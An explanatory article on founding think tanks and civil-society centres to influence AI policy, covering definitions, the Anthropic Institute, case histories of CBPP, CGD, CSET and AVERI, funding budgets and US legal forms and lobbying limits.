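# Founding think tanks and civil-society centres to influence AI policy

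## What these centres are and how they differ from AI companies and older institutes

AI policy centres are non-profit organisations that study how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence (AI) and try to influence what they do. Some are independent and some are part of a university. Their staff write reports, brief legislators and civil servants, answer government consultations and talk to journalists; some also campaign. They try to reach people in parliaments, ministries and regulators, and at the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most advanced models. Some centres want stricter rules for AI, some want fewer, and many focus mainly on one issue, such as jobs, computer chips or the testing of new models. The oldest date from the mid-2000s, and donors and researchers have founded them at a faster rate since 2019.

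### Think tanks, civil-society centres and advocacy groups

A think tank is a centre whose main product is policy research and advice. Scholars use the term more loosely, and McGann reports in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* that they have no agreed definition. McGann defines think tanks as permanent institutions whose research, analysis and advice help policymakers and the public make informed decisions, and includes those that belong to a university, a political party or a government. On this view, a think tank differs from a lobby in its research.

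A civil-society centre combines research with campaigning on behalf of a public interest or a group affected by a technology, such as warehouse workers or benefit claimants. An advocacy group mainly presses for particular laws or decisions, and any research it does supports that campaign.

Real organisations can fit more than one of these categories. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, does research and runs a computing cluster, so it resembles a think tank with a laboratory. It also lists advocacy among its projects, and in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) it announced that it had signed a statement attacking Anthropic's reputation for safety. The Future of Life Institute is closer to a civil-society centre. It campaigns in public on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, most recently with *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*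 (2026), but it also publishes a safety index and helps fund the field through grants. An advocacy group can also own a think tank. McGann counts the research arm of AARP, the American lobby for older people, as a "quasi-independent" think tank, meaning that an outside body provides most of its money and has a large say in how it runs.

Many of these mixtures are what the political scientist Kent Weaver, in a scheme McGann describes, calls advocacy think tanks. They do no original research but put their own slant on other people's research and promote it aggressively. McGann adds that they often have much more influence with policymakers than scholarly think tanks do.

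### The new centres since 2005

- 2005: the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study large risks to humanity; the university closed it in 2024.
- 2012: Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to study threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.
- 2014: the researcher danah boyd opened Data & Society in New York to study the social effects of data and automation.
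- 2017: Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University to study what AI does to rights, work and power.
- 2018: the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London to make data and AI serve the public.
- 2019: Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analyses technology for national security officials.
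- 2022: Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp launched the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington to speed up science, technology and industry.
- 2026: Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of advanced AI.

The two oldest centres grew out of academic work on human extinction. The New York and London centres worked on harms that people already faced, such as biased software and surveillance. From 2019, the American founders on this list tried more directly to influence officials and the policymaking process. McGann says that more than half of all think tanks are based at universities.

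### The Anthropic Institute and the three-way comparison

AI companies do their own policy research. Anthropic opened the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that it brought together about 30 people from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests the company's models to find the limits of their abilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run Anthropic's public policy for more than five years, leads the Institute. He told Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that its staff should double every year. The first recruits included an economics professor on leave and a researcher who had left OpenAI.

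The Institute is not a centre in the sense above, because it is part of a company that sells AI. McGann's typology would place it among for-profit research bodies that belong to a corporation. Anthropic's launch announcement formally gave lobbying to a separate Public Policy team, which covers subjects where the company already has a position, such as export controls and infrastructure. The two are only loosely separated, however. When the Institute published a report in June 2026 on AI that builds its own successors, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted that the company planned to take the same subject to lawmakers within months.

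Company funding has its clearest effect on salaries. Anthropic advertised an analyst's post at the Institute at $295,000 to $345,000 a year, which few non-profits could match for a comparable job. The table compares a company unit like this with a new centre and two established American institutes, Brookings and RAND. Its entries describe the usual case, and individual organisations differ.

| | New centre | Policy research unit in an AI company | Established institute |
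|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Foundations and rich individuals, often only a few | The company | Brookings: gifts, grants and an endowment. RAND: mostly government contracts |
| Who can stop publication | Its director and board, sometimes a host university; a donor can decline to renew | The company's management | The institute's management; for many contract studies, the agency that paid |
| Access to unreleased models | Only if a company agrees | Yes, as employees | Only if a company agrees |
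| Breadth of subject | One technology, or a few questions about it | AI, seen largely through the company's own models and customers | Many fields, from defence to health and education |
| Speed | Days or weeks for a memo | Quick to see internal data; the company decides when to release it | Months or years for a book or large study, days for a comment |
| Staff pay | Non-profit salaries | $295,000 to $345,000 for an analyst at the Anthropic Institute | Non-profit salaries |
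| Standing with officials | Rests on the reputation and contacts of a few people | Follows the company's own relations with the government | Decades of contact, and former officials on the staff |

None of the three is independent of its funders. Hartwig Pautz, another scholar whom McGann cites, divides independence into legal, financial and scholarly, and argues that no think tank can have complete independence and still influence policy. RAND is legally separate from the American government but depends almost entirely on government contracts, and an agency that commissions a study can often keep it from the public. McGann does not think that this necessarily distorts the research, and thinks more depends on the culture and working relationships that have developed over time. A defender of the Anthropic Institute could make the same argument, but the Institute is neither legally nor financially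 separate from Anthropic, so any independence it has must be scholarly. It has also had less than a year to develop the kind of culture and relationships that RAND has been building since 1948.

Standing with officials can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the research. When the Institute launched, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court*, and the company was suing 17 of those agencies. An official at one of them had good reason to hesitate before inviting the Institute in. A small centre with no contracts and no lawsuit does not have this problem.

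### What insiders can know and outsiders can say

The case for a company unit is that some facts exist only inside the company. The Institute's June report, *When AI builds itself*, used Anthropic's internal records to show how much AI already speeds up AI development. According to the report, Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. No outside centre could have produced that number, and none can check it without the company's help. The number is also hard to interpret, since more code is not the same as more progress. The Decoder, which gave the comparison as daily output against 2024, called the real productivity gain unclear.

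The same advantage extends to the people who use the models. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to describe their hopes and fears about AI, and nearly 81,000 took part. The team has also released a dataset for outside researchers, though the company decides what goes into it. In the research agenda it published for the Institute in May, Anthropic (2026) promises more detailed and more frequent data on how AI is changing work, more information on how AI tools have sped up the company itself, and studies of where society most needs protection against new threats.

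Insiders can also try to change the company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them, though he did not know whether it was possible, as The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported. An outside economist could recommend this, but McCrory's team can test it on the product. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose four trustees elect most of the company's board, according to Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). One of the four runs a leading national security think tank, so the older institutes have a connection to the company too.

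The company unit is weakest on publishing. Field asked Clark what would happen if the Institute found something that made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the founders shared similar values on disclosure, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency. That assurance from two people gives the researchers no right to publish over the company's objection. Clark also called safety research "not a cost center but a profit center", because customers buy from companies they trust. This reasoning works much less well for research that damages trust. The Institute also has no fixed allotment of the computing power it needs for its experiments. Apart from what goes to the main training of new models, Anthropic divides up computing power week by week according to what seems most important.

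At least two employees have quit OpenAI over its handling of economic research, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. Wired's sources said the company had become more guarded about releasing unwelcome findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes Cunningham's farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". These accounts come from unnamed sources and one departing employee, so they don't establish how often OpenAI held work back. They do show how a company could discourage research without forbidding it, if its researchers can tell which findings are welcome.

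A company can also dissolve the unit. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for highly capable AI, and moved the staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). The team's leader, Miles Brundage, later launched AVERI. OpenAI's newer "strategic futures" team, led by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, handles both proposals to governments and the laboratory's internal governance, according to *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese trade-press article by Xu Xiaofei (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, gives research and lobbying to different teams.

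Outsiders can say that a company should not be doing what it is doing. The Anthropic Institute's June report warned that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control, and the company argued for the option of a verifiable global pause, but these warnings were about the technology in general. In November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build what it warned about, and the Future of Life Institute published its own condemnation the same day. Whether or not the charge is fair, a unit on Anthropic's payroll would have been very unlikely to make it that week.

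Outsiders are free to criticise AI companies, but they need a company's consent to access its models and records. Some get that access while being paid by the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside it, but conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also fund work done elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, committed $200 million in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). A centre that takes neither money nor access from the companies stays free to criticise them, but has to rely on what they choose to publish, what governments can make them disclose and what former employees will tell it.

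### Agenda-setting and counterfactual impact

One way to judge whether these bodies matter is by their agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems decision-makers attend to before anyone has chosen a solution. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings in a year. If a centre persuades the committee to spend one on AI and entry-level jobs, it has helped to set the agenda, even if the committee then ignores every remedy the centre proposes. Credit for this is hard to divide. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote about AI that improves itself, followed by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026 and the two campaigning non-profits in November. If a legislature takes up the subject in 2027, all four could claim some credit, but none could easily show how much it deserves.

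Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the centre. Suppose a centre proposes requiring AI companies to report serious accidents, and a government passes that law. If ministers would have done so anyway, the centre had no impact on the law, however often officials cite its report. If the law had a 30 per cent chance of passing without the centre and a 50 per cent chance with it, the centre added 20 percentage points. If the law would otherwise have passed two years later, the impact is two extra years of accident reports. A strict estimate also subtracts whatever the same staff and money would have achieved elsewhere.

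The Anthropic Institute's three teams were already publishing before March 2026, so not all of their output counts as the Institute's impact. Its impact is the difference made by the merger, the new recruits and Clark's full attention, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had left the three teams as they were.

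## Deciding whether to found a new centre, and starting it

Someone who wants to influence AI policy can found a centre, start a programme inside an existing one, or take a job at one. Founding usually costs the most and takes the longest. A founder should therefore have some reason to think that the same people and money would achieve less at a centre that already has a payroll, a board and contacts in government.

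Working at an existing think tank is a low-commitment way to find out whether to found one. Alec Stapp told the McKinsey Global Institute's podcast that before co-founding IFP he had spent five years at several Washington think tanks, on the centre left and the centre right. On Think Tanks, which studies and advises think tanks, asks would-be founders in *Build a think tank* whether they are sure they want one. The alternatives it suggests include writing a blog, starting a consultancy, joining the civil service and running for office.

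A programme inside an existing organisation can start much faster than a new centre. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank based in Washington and Silicon Valley, started one in June 2026 (FAI, *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program*, 2026). Frontier Legal Defense is meant to be a rapid-response team of lawyers that goes to court against government overreach in AI, concentrated power, and companies that use the rules to protect their position. FAI put its general counsel, Tim Hwang, formerly Google's global policy lead for AI, in charge. The programme was still looking for litigators and money when FAI announced it, but it had a leader, a press officer and a parent organisation that donors could look up. If the money doesn't come, FAI can drop the project without closing an organisation. The drawback is that a programme shares its leader's time with the host, and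 the host's management can stop a lawsuit it dislikes.

Stapp argues for founding a new think tank because old ones are hard to change. Those that work on many issues fought for positions in the 1990s and 2000s, and their leaders don't welcome a newcomer who wants to reverse one. IFP could also choose its donors afresh, and it takes money from individuals and foundations but not from companies. It could design jobs in which the same person does the research, talks to journalists and visits congressional offices, whereas older institutes give these tasks to separate departments. MacDonald and Moss (2014), two senior staff members of the Center for Global Development, make a similar point in *Building a Think-and-Do Tank* about the pleasure of working where almost nobody says that an idea has been tried before. All three were praising their own young institutes, so they may overstate the advantages.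 Their argument still suggests that if a host already agrees with the founder and would give the subject enough attention, a programme there is probably the better choice.

### Where the demand comes from

A new centre also needs people who want its work. Bertelli and Wenger's *Demanding Information* (2009) offers a theory of why legislators might. A legislator on a committee usually already has a preferred policy and has to defend it in debate. Research makes the defence more credible, and getting it takes little more than a staff member's phone call to a think tank. Opponents on the committee want research for their side too. Entrepreneurs notice this demand and found think tanks to meet it. The further apart legislators' policy preferences are, the more research they want, so a more polarised Congress should lead to more think tanks.

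Bertelli and Wenger tested the prediction on think tanks founded in the United States from 1903 to 2003. They compared the number of foundings with polarisation in the House of Representatives and controlled for market conditions that make a think tank a more or less attractive use of money. Foundings rose with polarisation. The result held when they measured polarisation in the Senate instead, and when they allowed for various trends over time.

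In this theory, legislators want support for the policy they already favour, rather than help finding the best one. A study that leans their way is useful to them as long as it meets normal research standards, so a think tank gains from having predictable leanings and careful methods.

Bertelli and Wenger's main source recorded think tanks at a single point in time, so it would have missed many that had already closed. They acknowledge this weakness but believe few think tanks are missing. However, older think tanks had more time to close before the count, so the omissions would exaggerate the recent growth in foundings, which came as polarisation was rising.

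Cuts to Congress's own research bodies are another possible explanation for the demand for think tanks, besides polarisation. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* compares witnesses from six think tanks at congressional hearings with witnesses from those bodies. When Congress cut the bodies' budgets in the mid-1990s, the number of think-tank witnesses rose sharply. The largest jump in polarisation in Bertelli and Wenger's data came at the same time, between the Congress that ended in January 1995 and the next one, so the two causes are difficult to separate. Fagan (2022), in *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks*, found the link between partisan think tanks and polarisation so close that the think tanks are probably a channel through which other forces polarise Congress. Under any of these explanations, demand for a centre's papers is only weak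 evidence that the centre will change a decision, since many of the people asking for them have already made up their minds.

### Three tests for a topic

IFP chose its first subjects with three tests borrowed from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. A topic should be important, meaning that a change would matter a great deal. It should be neglected, because one more researcher adds little where hundreds already work. It should also be tractable, meaning that a change is politically possible. Stapp said that he and Watney applied the tests with rough rules of thumb and some evidence from economics. They settled on high-skilled immigration, biosecurity and how the government funds science.

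Science funding shows how they reasoned. The American government is the world's largest funder of research, so a small improvement in how it chooses projects could be worth a lot. Few people oppose getting more discoveries from the same budget. IFP proposed a pilot lottery in which an agency would fund a random selection of the applications it had narrowly rejected, then compare their later citations and patents with those of applications it had narrowly accepted. If the two groups did equally well, the agency would know that its selection process added little.

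The tests can conflict. Some topics are neglected because everyone who looked at them gave up, and an important topic rarely stays neglected for long. IFP also looked for tractable topics by avoiding the most heated disputes, where Bertelli and Wenger's theory would predict the most demand. A centre that works on a bitterly divided question may find many legislators who want its papers but very few whose votes it can change. Fewer legislators will seek its work on a quieter question, but it will have a better chance of persuading each of them. AI policy as a whole is no longer neglected in 2026, so a founder has to apply the tests to a narrower topic, such as audits, which AVERI chose.

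### Four foundings

**The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), 1981.** CBPP studies how American tax and budget policy affects people on low incomes. It began as a response to President Reagan's first budget, which cut $35 billion of federal spending, 70 per cent of it from programmes for the poor. Suzanne Kahn writes in *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* that the cuts caught liberals unprepared. Dick Boone, director of the Field Foundation in New York, and his associate Robert Stein had the idea for a centre that could analyse such proposals quickly. Boone had helped run President Johnson's War on Poverty in the 1960s, then left to found a group that monitored it from outside.

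Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Suzanne Kahn's history. Open Philanthropy's own commentary, *The Founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, quotes Stein's recollection that he and Boone never considered anyone but Bob Greenstein as director. Greenstein had run the federal Food and Nutrition Service under President Carter, according to AAPSS's *About Robert Greenstein*, and the foundation had already worked with him on a smaller project. The foundation committed $175,000 for the first year and $150,000 for the second, with no formal restrictions, and asked CBPP to find other donors so that the foundation could then give less. Greenstein made most of the important decisions.

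**The Center for Global Development (CGD), 2001.** CGD tries to change rich countries' policies towards poor ones. Its founding donor, Ed Scott, had made a fortune as a co-founder of the software company BEA Systems. In 2000 he saw a television documentary about Nicaragua's debts and began looking for an organisation that worked on debt relief. According to Soskis's *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, Scott first planned to fly former presidents round the world in a private jet to persuade rich countries to forgive the debts. At a meeting in Washington in the summer of 2001, Gene Sperling, formerly President Clinton's chief economic adviser, steered him towards a think tank covering development in general. As Scott remembers it, Sperling said that the White House had never had anyone to call for credible information on the subject.

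Scott then asked around for a leader. He recalls that two of his advisers recommended Nancy Birdsall within an hour of each other. One of them was Fred Bergsten, who ran the Institute for International Economics (IIE), a respected Washington think tank. Birdsall had held senior posts at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Carnegie Endowment. Scott first paid for a book on debt relief that Birdsall co-wrote, which let him see her work before he committed to a centre.

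They also considered running the project as a programme within an existing institution. Birdsall suggested that Carnegie might house it, but Carnegie's president wasn't particularly interested in development. Bergsten thought of housing it at IIE, but Scott refused because he wanted a large role and IIE already had its own board. Bergsten came to agree, though his reason was that trade and monetary policy would always overshadow development at IIE.

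In November 2001 Scott pledged $25 million. He gave $5 million of it to IIE, which housed the new centre for its first six months and guaranteed its lease. He kept the other $20 million and paid it out quarterly as costs arose. The plan was to spend it over five years, with a limit of $5 million in any one year. Scott became chairman of the board and pressed for practical results, warning that he had not set out to build "a sandbox for economists". But he left the decisions to Birdsall, including some he told her were stupid.

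CSET opened in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, described in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The money went to Georgetown University, so CSET had a legal home from the first day. Its leader was Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy does not say in its account of the grant who first had the idea, but it did check Matheny's reputation in off-the-record conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. Matheny's founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

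**AVERI, 2026.** Miles Brundage had the idea for AVERI and then looked for donors. He had left OpenAI after seven years, convinced that AI companies were writing their own rules on safety testing because nobody made them use outsiders. He co-founded the institute in 2025, and his *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status of a charity. AVERI works out what an audit of an AI company should involve and how to get companies to accept one, but it does not carry out audits itself.

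AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its public launch in January 2026, of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The donors included Coefficient Giving, several smaller foundations and investors, some employees of AI companies, and an insurer of AI risks that would benefit if audits became normal.

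### The funder's case for CSET

Funders seldom publish their reasons for starting a centre in as much detail as Open Philanthropy did for CSET. It argued that if AI kept improving quickly, people would increasingly call for the government to act, and the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Good advice could be very valuable at that point, so someone had to set up a source of it beforehand.

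The second part of the case was that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, a view Open Philanthropy shared with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Being ahead doesn't prevent accidents or dangers that arise from the whole system, such as an arms race or a country's fear that it must use a weapon first or lose it. Open Philanthropy thought pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such risks much worse, and that officials would listen to someone with Matheny's background.

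It then set out four reservations. The first was that the grant might be premature, since the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, and useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give. The second was that if CSET succeeded in drawing attention to AI and security, it could bring on regulation too early. The third was dependence on Matheny, whose departure would make Open Philanthropy reconsider its support. The last was that any new organisation runs into serious problems that nobody anticipated.

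Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failed grants if a few succeed on a large scale. Only the third reservation, about Matheny leaving, included an event that would trigger a review. He left in 2021, and Open Philanthropy continued to support CSET with more funding. The second reservation, about premature regulation, was much harder to act on. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully, but it did not say how anyone would recognise premature regulation or trace it to CSET.

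### A crowded field and an empty niche

CGD does not seem to have filled an empty niche, though founders are often advised to find one, and the test of neglectedness is a version of that advice. The Overseas Development Council (ODC) had worked on development in Washington since 1969 and closed only at the end of 2000. Britain had the Overseas Development Institute. In 2005 the Brookings Institution opened its own development centre, which closed after five years.

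ODC was still open during the years when, by Scott's account, Sperling had nobody to call. At least one important potential user of its work therefore thought the niche was empty when it wasn't. Former insiders told Soskis that ODC had leaned too heavily on academic research and on foreign aid, and that fear of losing its donors had made it timid. When the Ford Foundation withdrew its funding, ODC could not replace it. ODC had offered its presidency to Birdsall, who turned it down.

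CGD gained from this failure. Bergsten had recently searched for someone to rescue ODC, so he had a name ready when Scott asked for one. Birdsall concluded from the collapse that the new centre should make use of being in Washington and cover trade and migration as well as aid, stay large enough to publish regularly, and show staff and donors from the start that it would last. A founder who moves into a field that another centre has just left can use its contacts and learn from its mistakes.

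Luck helped as well. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came two months before Scott's pledge and made American politicians care about poor countries again. The Gates Foundation was growing fast and wanted economists to work with. One former ODC researcher thought that ODC might have recovered if its donors had waited a few years, though Bergsten believed it had declined too far.

CBPP also entered a field where the Urban Institute, Mathematica and others already studied poverty in great detail. But those organisations depended on federal contracts, which Reagan was cutting, and Greenstein told the Field Foundation that nobody had been able to analyse the effects of the new policies quickly. Suzanne Kahn found that CBPP worked on a fairly broad range of subjects from early on and specialised in the politics of the budget process. She disagrees with several scholars who attribute its rise to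 specialising in food and welfare policy.

A list of organisations that mention a subject on their websites is a poor guide to whether a niche is empty. A founder learns more from the officials who would use the work, by asking whom they call now and how long they wait for an answer. Unhappy customers don't guarantee success, however, because ODC's customers were unhappy for years before anyone with money acted.

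### What the first year costs

AVERI's goal of $13 million would pay for 14 people for two years, at about $464,000 per person per year. That has to cover all the institute's spending, including salaries, benefits, rent, travel and outside experts. The budget is tighter than it seems because an analyst on the Anthropic Institute's advertised pay would use up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of that amount, and Jeremy Kahn notes that the companies AVERI wants audited often hire away the few people qualified to audit them. The $7.5 million that AVERI had at its launch would last about 14 months with all 14 people in post.

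The table shows approximately what the four first-year sums are worth in 2026 dollars. American consumer prices are now roughly 3.6 times their 1981 level, a little under 1.9 times their 2001 level and 1.3 times their 2019 level. The last column divides each sum by AVERI's cost per staff-year.

| Centre | Commitment | First-year sum | In 2026 dollars | Staff-years at AVERI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
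| CBPP, 1981 | $175,000, then $150,000 | $175,000 | $0.6 million | Between 1 and 2 |
| CGD, 2001 | $25 million, of which $20 million over five years for the centre itself | At most $5 million | At most $9 million | At most 20 |
| CSET, 2019 | $55 million over five years | $11 million on average | $14 million | About 30 |
| AVERI, 2026 | Goal of $13 million for two years | $6.5 million on average | $6.5 million | 14 |

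CSET's annual budget was more than twenty times CBPP's in real terms, yet CBPP has lasted for 45 years. Open Philanthropy doubted that a new organisation with a senior founder could have a similar effect today with grants as small as CBPP's, even after adjusting for inflation. It is probably right about Washington. On Think Tanks, which writes largely for founders in poorer countries, describes a much cheaper model with borrowed rooms, part-time associates and no office. The founders of such a centre work for little or no pay at first, so its true cost is higher than its accounts show.

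### Why senior people want a long pledge

Senior economists at the World Bank have secure jobs and pensions, and Todd Moss of CGD told Soskis that such people won't leave if they suspect a new employer may be unable to pay them in two years. Scott's pledge dealt with that fear, and CGD quickly recruited from the World Bank and the Treasury. The length of a pledge matters as well as its size. Someone who joins a centre a year after it opens has four more years of funding ahead under a five-year pledge, but only one under a two-year budget like AVERI's.

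A pledge can help a new centre before the money is paid. Birdsall found that Scott's pledge worked as a signal to recruits and donors even while he still held the funds. When other donors began to give, she and Scott agreed to slow his payments so the pledge would last longer, and about $3.5 million of it was still unspent at the end of 2015. The pledge also allowed her to turn down work. Moss said development think tanks without such backing easily become consulting firms that bid for short contracts.

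MacDonald and Moss advise starting with flexible money, "but not too much". About three-quarters of CGD's money has come to be tied to specific programmes, and they treat a project that can't attract its own funding after several years as one that has probably gone wrong. A centre with a large enough pledge could avoid that test for a long time. CBPP had no long-term pledge and still got Greenstein, the director its funders wanted. But he was joining as the founder of a centre for a cause he believed in, so his decision may not show what the tenth person hired would do.

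### Why four survivors cannot prove a recipe

The four stories don't show how often a centre succeeds when its donors find a well-connected leader, provide flexible money and keep out of the way. CBPP and CGD fit that description well, and Open Philanthropy pointed out the resemblance, but it commissioned histories of centres that were already famous for succeeding. Those histories would read the same even if most centres founded this way had failed. To test the method, someone would have to count all the centres that began this way, including those that closed, and compare their survival with that of centres that began differently. Nobody in these accounts has done so.

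The stories also come mostly from founders, staff and friends looking back on a success. They praise the leader, as people usually do after an organisation has done well. AVERI is less than a year old and is listed only as an example of how founders begin now.

Four cases can still show that a condition is unnecessary. CBPP had no large pledge, CGD entered a field where others already worked, and CSET was not legally independent. The idea came from the donor in two cases and from the leader in one. The only feature all four share is a leader with an existing reputation in the field and experience inside government, an international bank or a leading company. It is therefore sensible to look for such a leader, but many failed centres may have had one too.

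### The first steps in order

*Build a think tank* says that no recipe exists, but it puts its questions in a definite order, starting with purpose. On Think Tanks' *Building a think tank* (2022), a short overview of the guide, calls the reason for founding the most important question and says founders should return to it whenever they have to make a choice. After settling the purpose, the founder studies the political setting, the likely donors and the competition, and picks the subjects to work on.

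The guide turns next to the board, and then to the leader. The 2016 article it builds on, Enrique Mendizabal's *Setting up a think tank* for On Think Tanks, puts the leader first. Mendizabal advises against well-known board members who have no time for the role, and wants a leader who will commit to at least five years and can manage and communicate as well as do research. In practice, the order depends on who starts the centre. Scott and Boone had money and an idea, and needed a leader before a board. Where the founder is also the leader, as at AVERI, an early board is more useful because there is no single donor to question the founder's decisions.

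A new centre should publish its first work quickly. Mendizabal warns new think tanks against disappearing for months to write one large academic study. He suggests a package that they can repeat for each subject: a review of the existing research, with a blog post on each important paper, then a background paper, three short policy briefs and an event for each brief. A founder can begin the reading and the blog posts before raising any serious money, and then has work to show donors. CGD began with a book on debt relief, and AVERI with a long paper on auditing that had more than 30 co-authors. But both centres had something to show when they opened, because Scott paid for the book before CGD existed and AVERI published its paper on the day it launched.

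## Choosing a legal form and a host

A founder can publish without a legal form, but a centre needs a legal entity, either its own or a host's, to accept a grant, employ an analyst or sign a lease. The choice affects who can overrule the director, how much the centre can lobby for a bill and which donors can give to it.

### Five forms in the United States

The set-up times below are typical, but they vary with the host and with the backlog at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority.

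| Form | Set-up time | Hiring and publication | Bills and candidates | Who can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Months, longer if the university has to approve a new unit | The university employs the staff and sets pay and hiring rules; academic freedom usually protects publication | Shares the university's lobbying limit; no support for candidates | Anyone, with a tax deduction; the university usually takes a share for overheads |
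| Independent charity, 501(c)(3) | Days to incorporate, often six months or more for the IRS's decision | Its own board decides | Limited lobbying; no support for candidates | Anyone, with a deduction, but it needs enough different donors |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Weeks | The sponsor employs the staff and has the last word | Shares the sponsor's lobbying limit; no support for candidates | Anyone, with a deduction; the sponsor often keeps 5 to 10 per cent |
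| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Days to incorporate, then a notice to the IRS within 60 days | Its own board decides | Unlimited lobbying; may support candidates if that is not its main activity | Anyone, without a deduction; foundations only under strict conditions |
| Charity paired with a 501(c)(4) | As for a charity, plus a second organisation | Two boards, which may overlap | The charity does research and some lobbying; the partner does the rest | Both groups of donors, into separate accounts |

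A university suits a centre with one very large donor. American law treats universities as public charities regardless of who funds them, so Georgetown could accept $55 million for CSET from Open Philanthropy without having to show that CSET had other supporters. An independent charity with the same single donor would have had serious trouble with the public support test, described below. However, a centre at a university has to accept the university's pay scales and pace of hiring.

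A quicker option is a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money for a new project and employs its staff until the project has its own legal status. In the usual arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, so any board the project sets up can only advise. All the sponsor's projects also share one lobbying limit. Before signing, a founder should ask how much of that limit is left and whether the project can leave with its money, staff and name.

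The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, chose to be a 501(c)(4), which can spend its whole budget on lobbying. This form makes it harder to raise money from foundations. A private foundation cannot earmark money for lobbying and must supervise how a group that is not a charity spends its grant, so many give only to charities. Individual donors cannot deduct their gifts but gain some privacy. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax, suggests that this relative anonymity might be one reason the campaign activity of 501(c)(4) groups has grown significantly in recent decades.

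Pairing the two forms gives a centre access to both kinds of money. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a 501(c)(4) partner called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Paired organisations can share staff and an office if each pays its share of the cost. The charity can give its partner money, but a grant that the partner is free to spend on lobbying counts towards the charity's lobbying limit, and none of the charity's money can go to election campaigns. Two boards and two sets of accounts are a lot of work for a small centre, so pairing makes sense mainly for one that wants to lobby more than a charity can.

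### How much a charity may lobby

By default, a 501(c)(3) charity can lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what it does, but the law gives no figure for this limit. The IRS considers the time staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) reports that most tax practitioners consider it safe for lobbying to make up 3 to 5 per cent of a charity's overall activity.

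A charity can replace this vague test with a numerical one by filing a form with the IRS. Lawyers call this the 501(h) election, after the section of the tax code that allows it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the limit as a percentage of what the charity spends on its charitable purposes, and the percentage falls as spending rises. For a charity that spends $6.5 million a year, which is the rate AVERI planned, the sum is:

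| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5 million | 5% | $250,000 |
| **Total: $6.5 million** | **7.3% on average** | **$475,000** |

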